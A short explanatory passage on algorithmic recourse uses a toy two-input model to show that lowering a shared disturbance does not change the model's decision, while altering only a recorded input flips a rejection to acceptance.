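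Whether a person can make that change depends on how the inputs are produced. Suppose a model accepts anyone for whom $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, where $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$. Someone with $y = -1$ and $e = 3$ has inputs of 2 and 3, so the output is −1 and the model rejects them. The second input has a relevance of −3, so lowering it would seem to help. If the person lowers the disturbance $e$ to 1, both inputs fall, to 0 and 1, and the output is still −1. If they change only the recorded value of the second input to 1, the output rises to 1 and the model accepts them, although $y$ is still −1.
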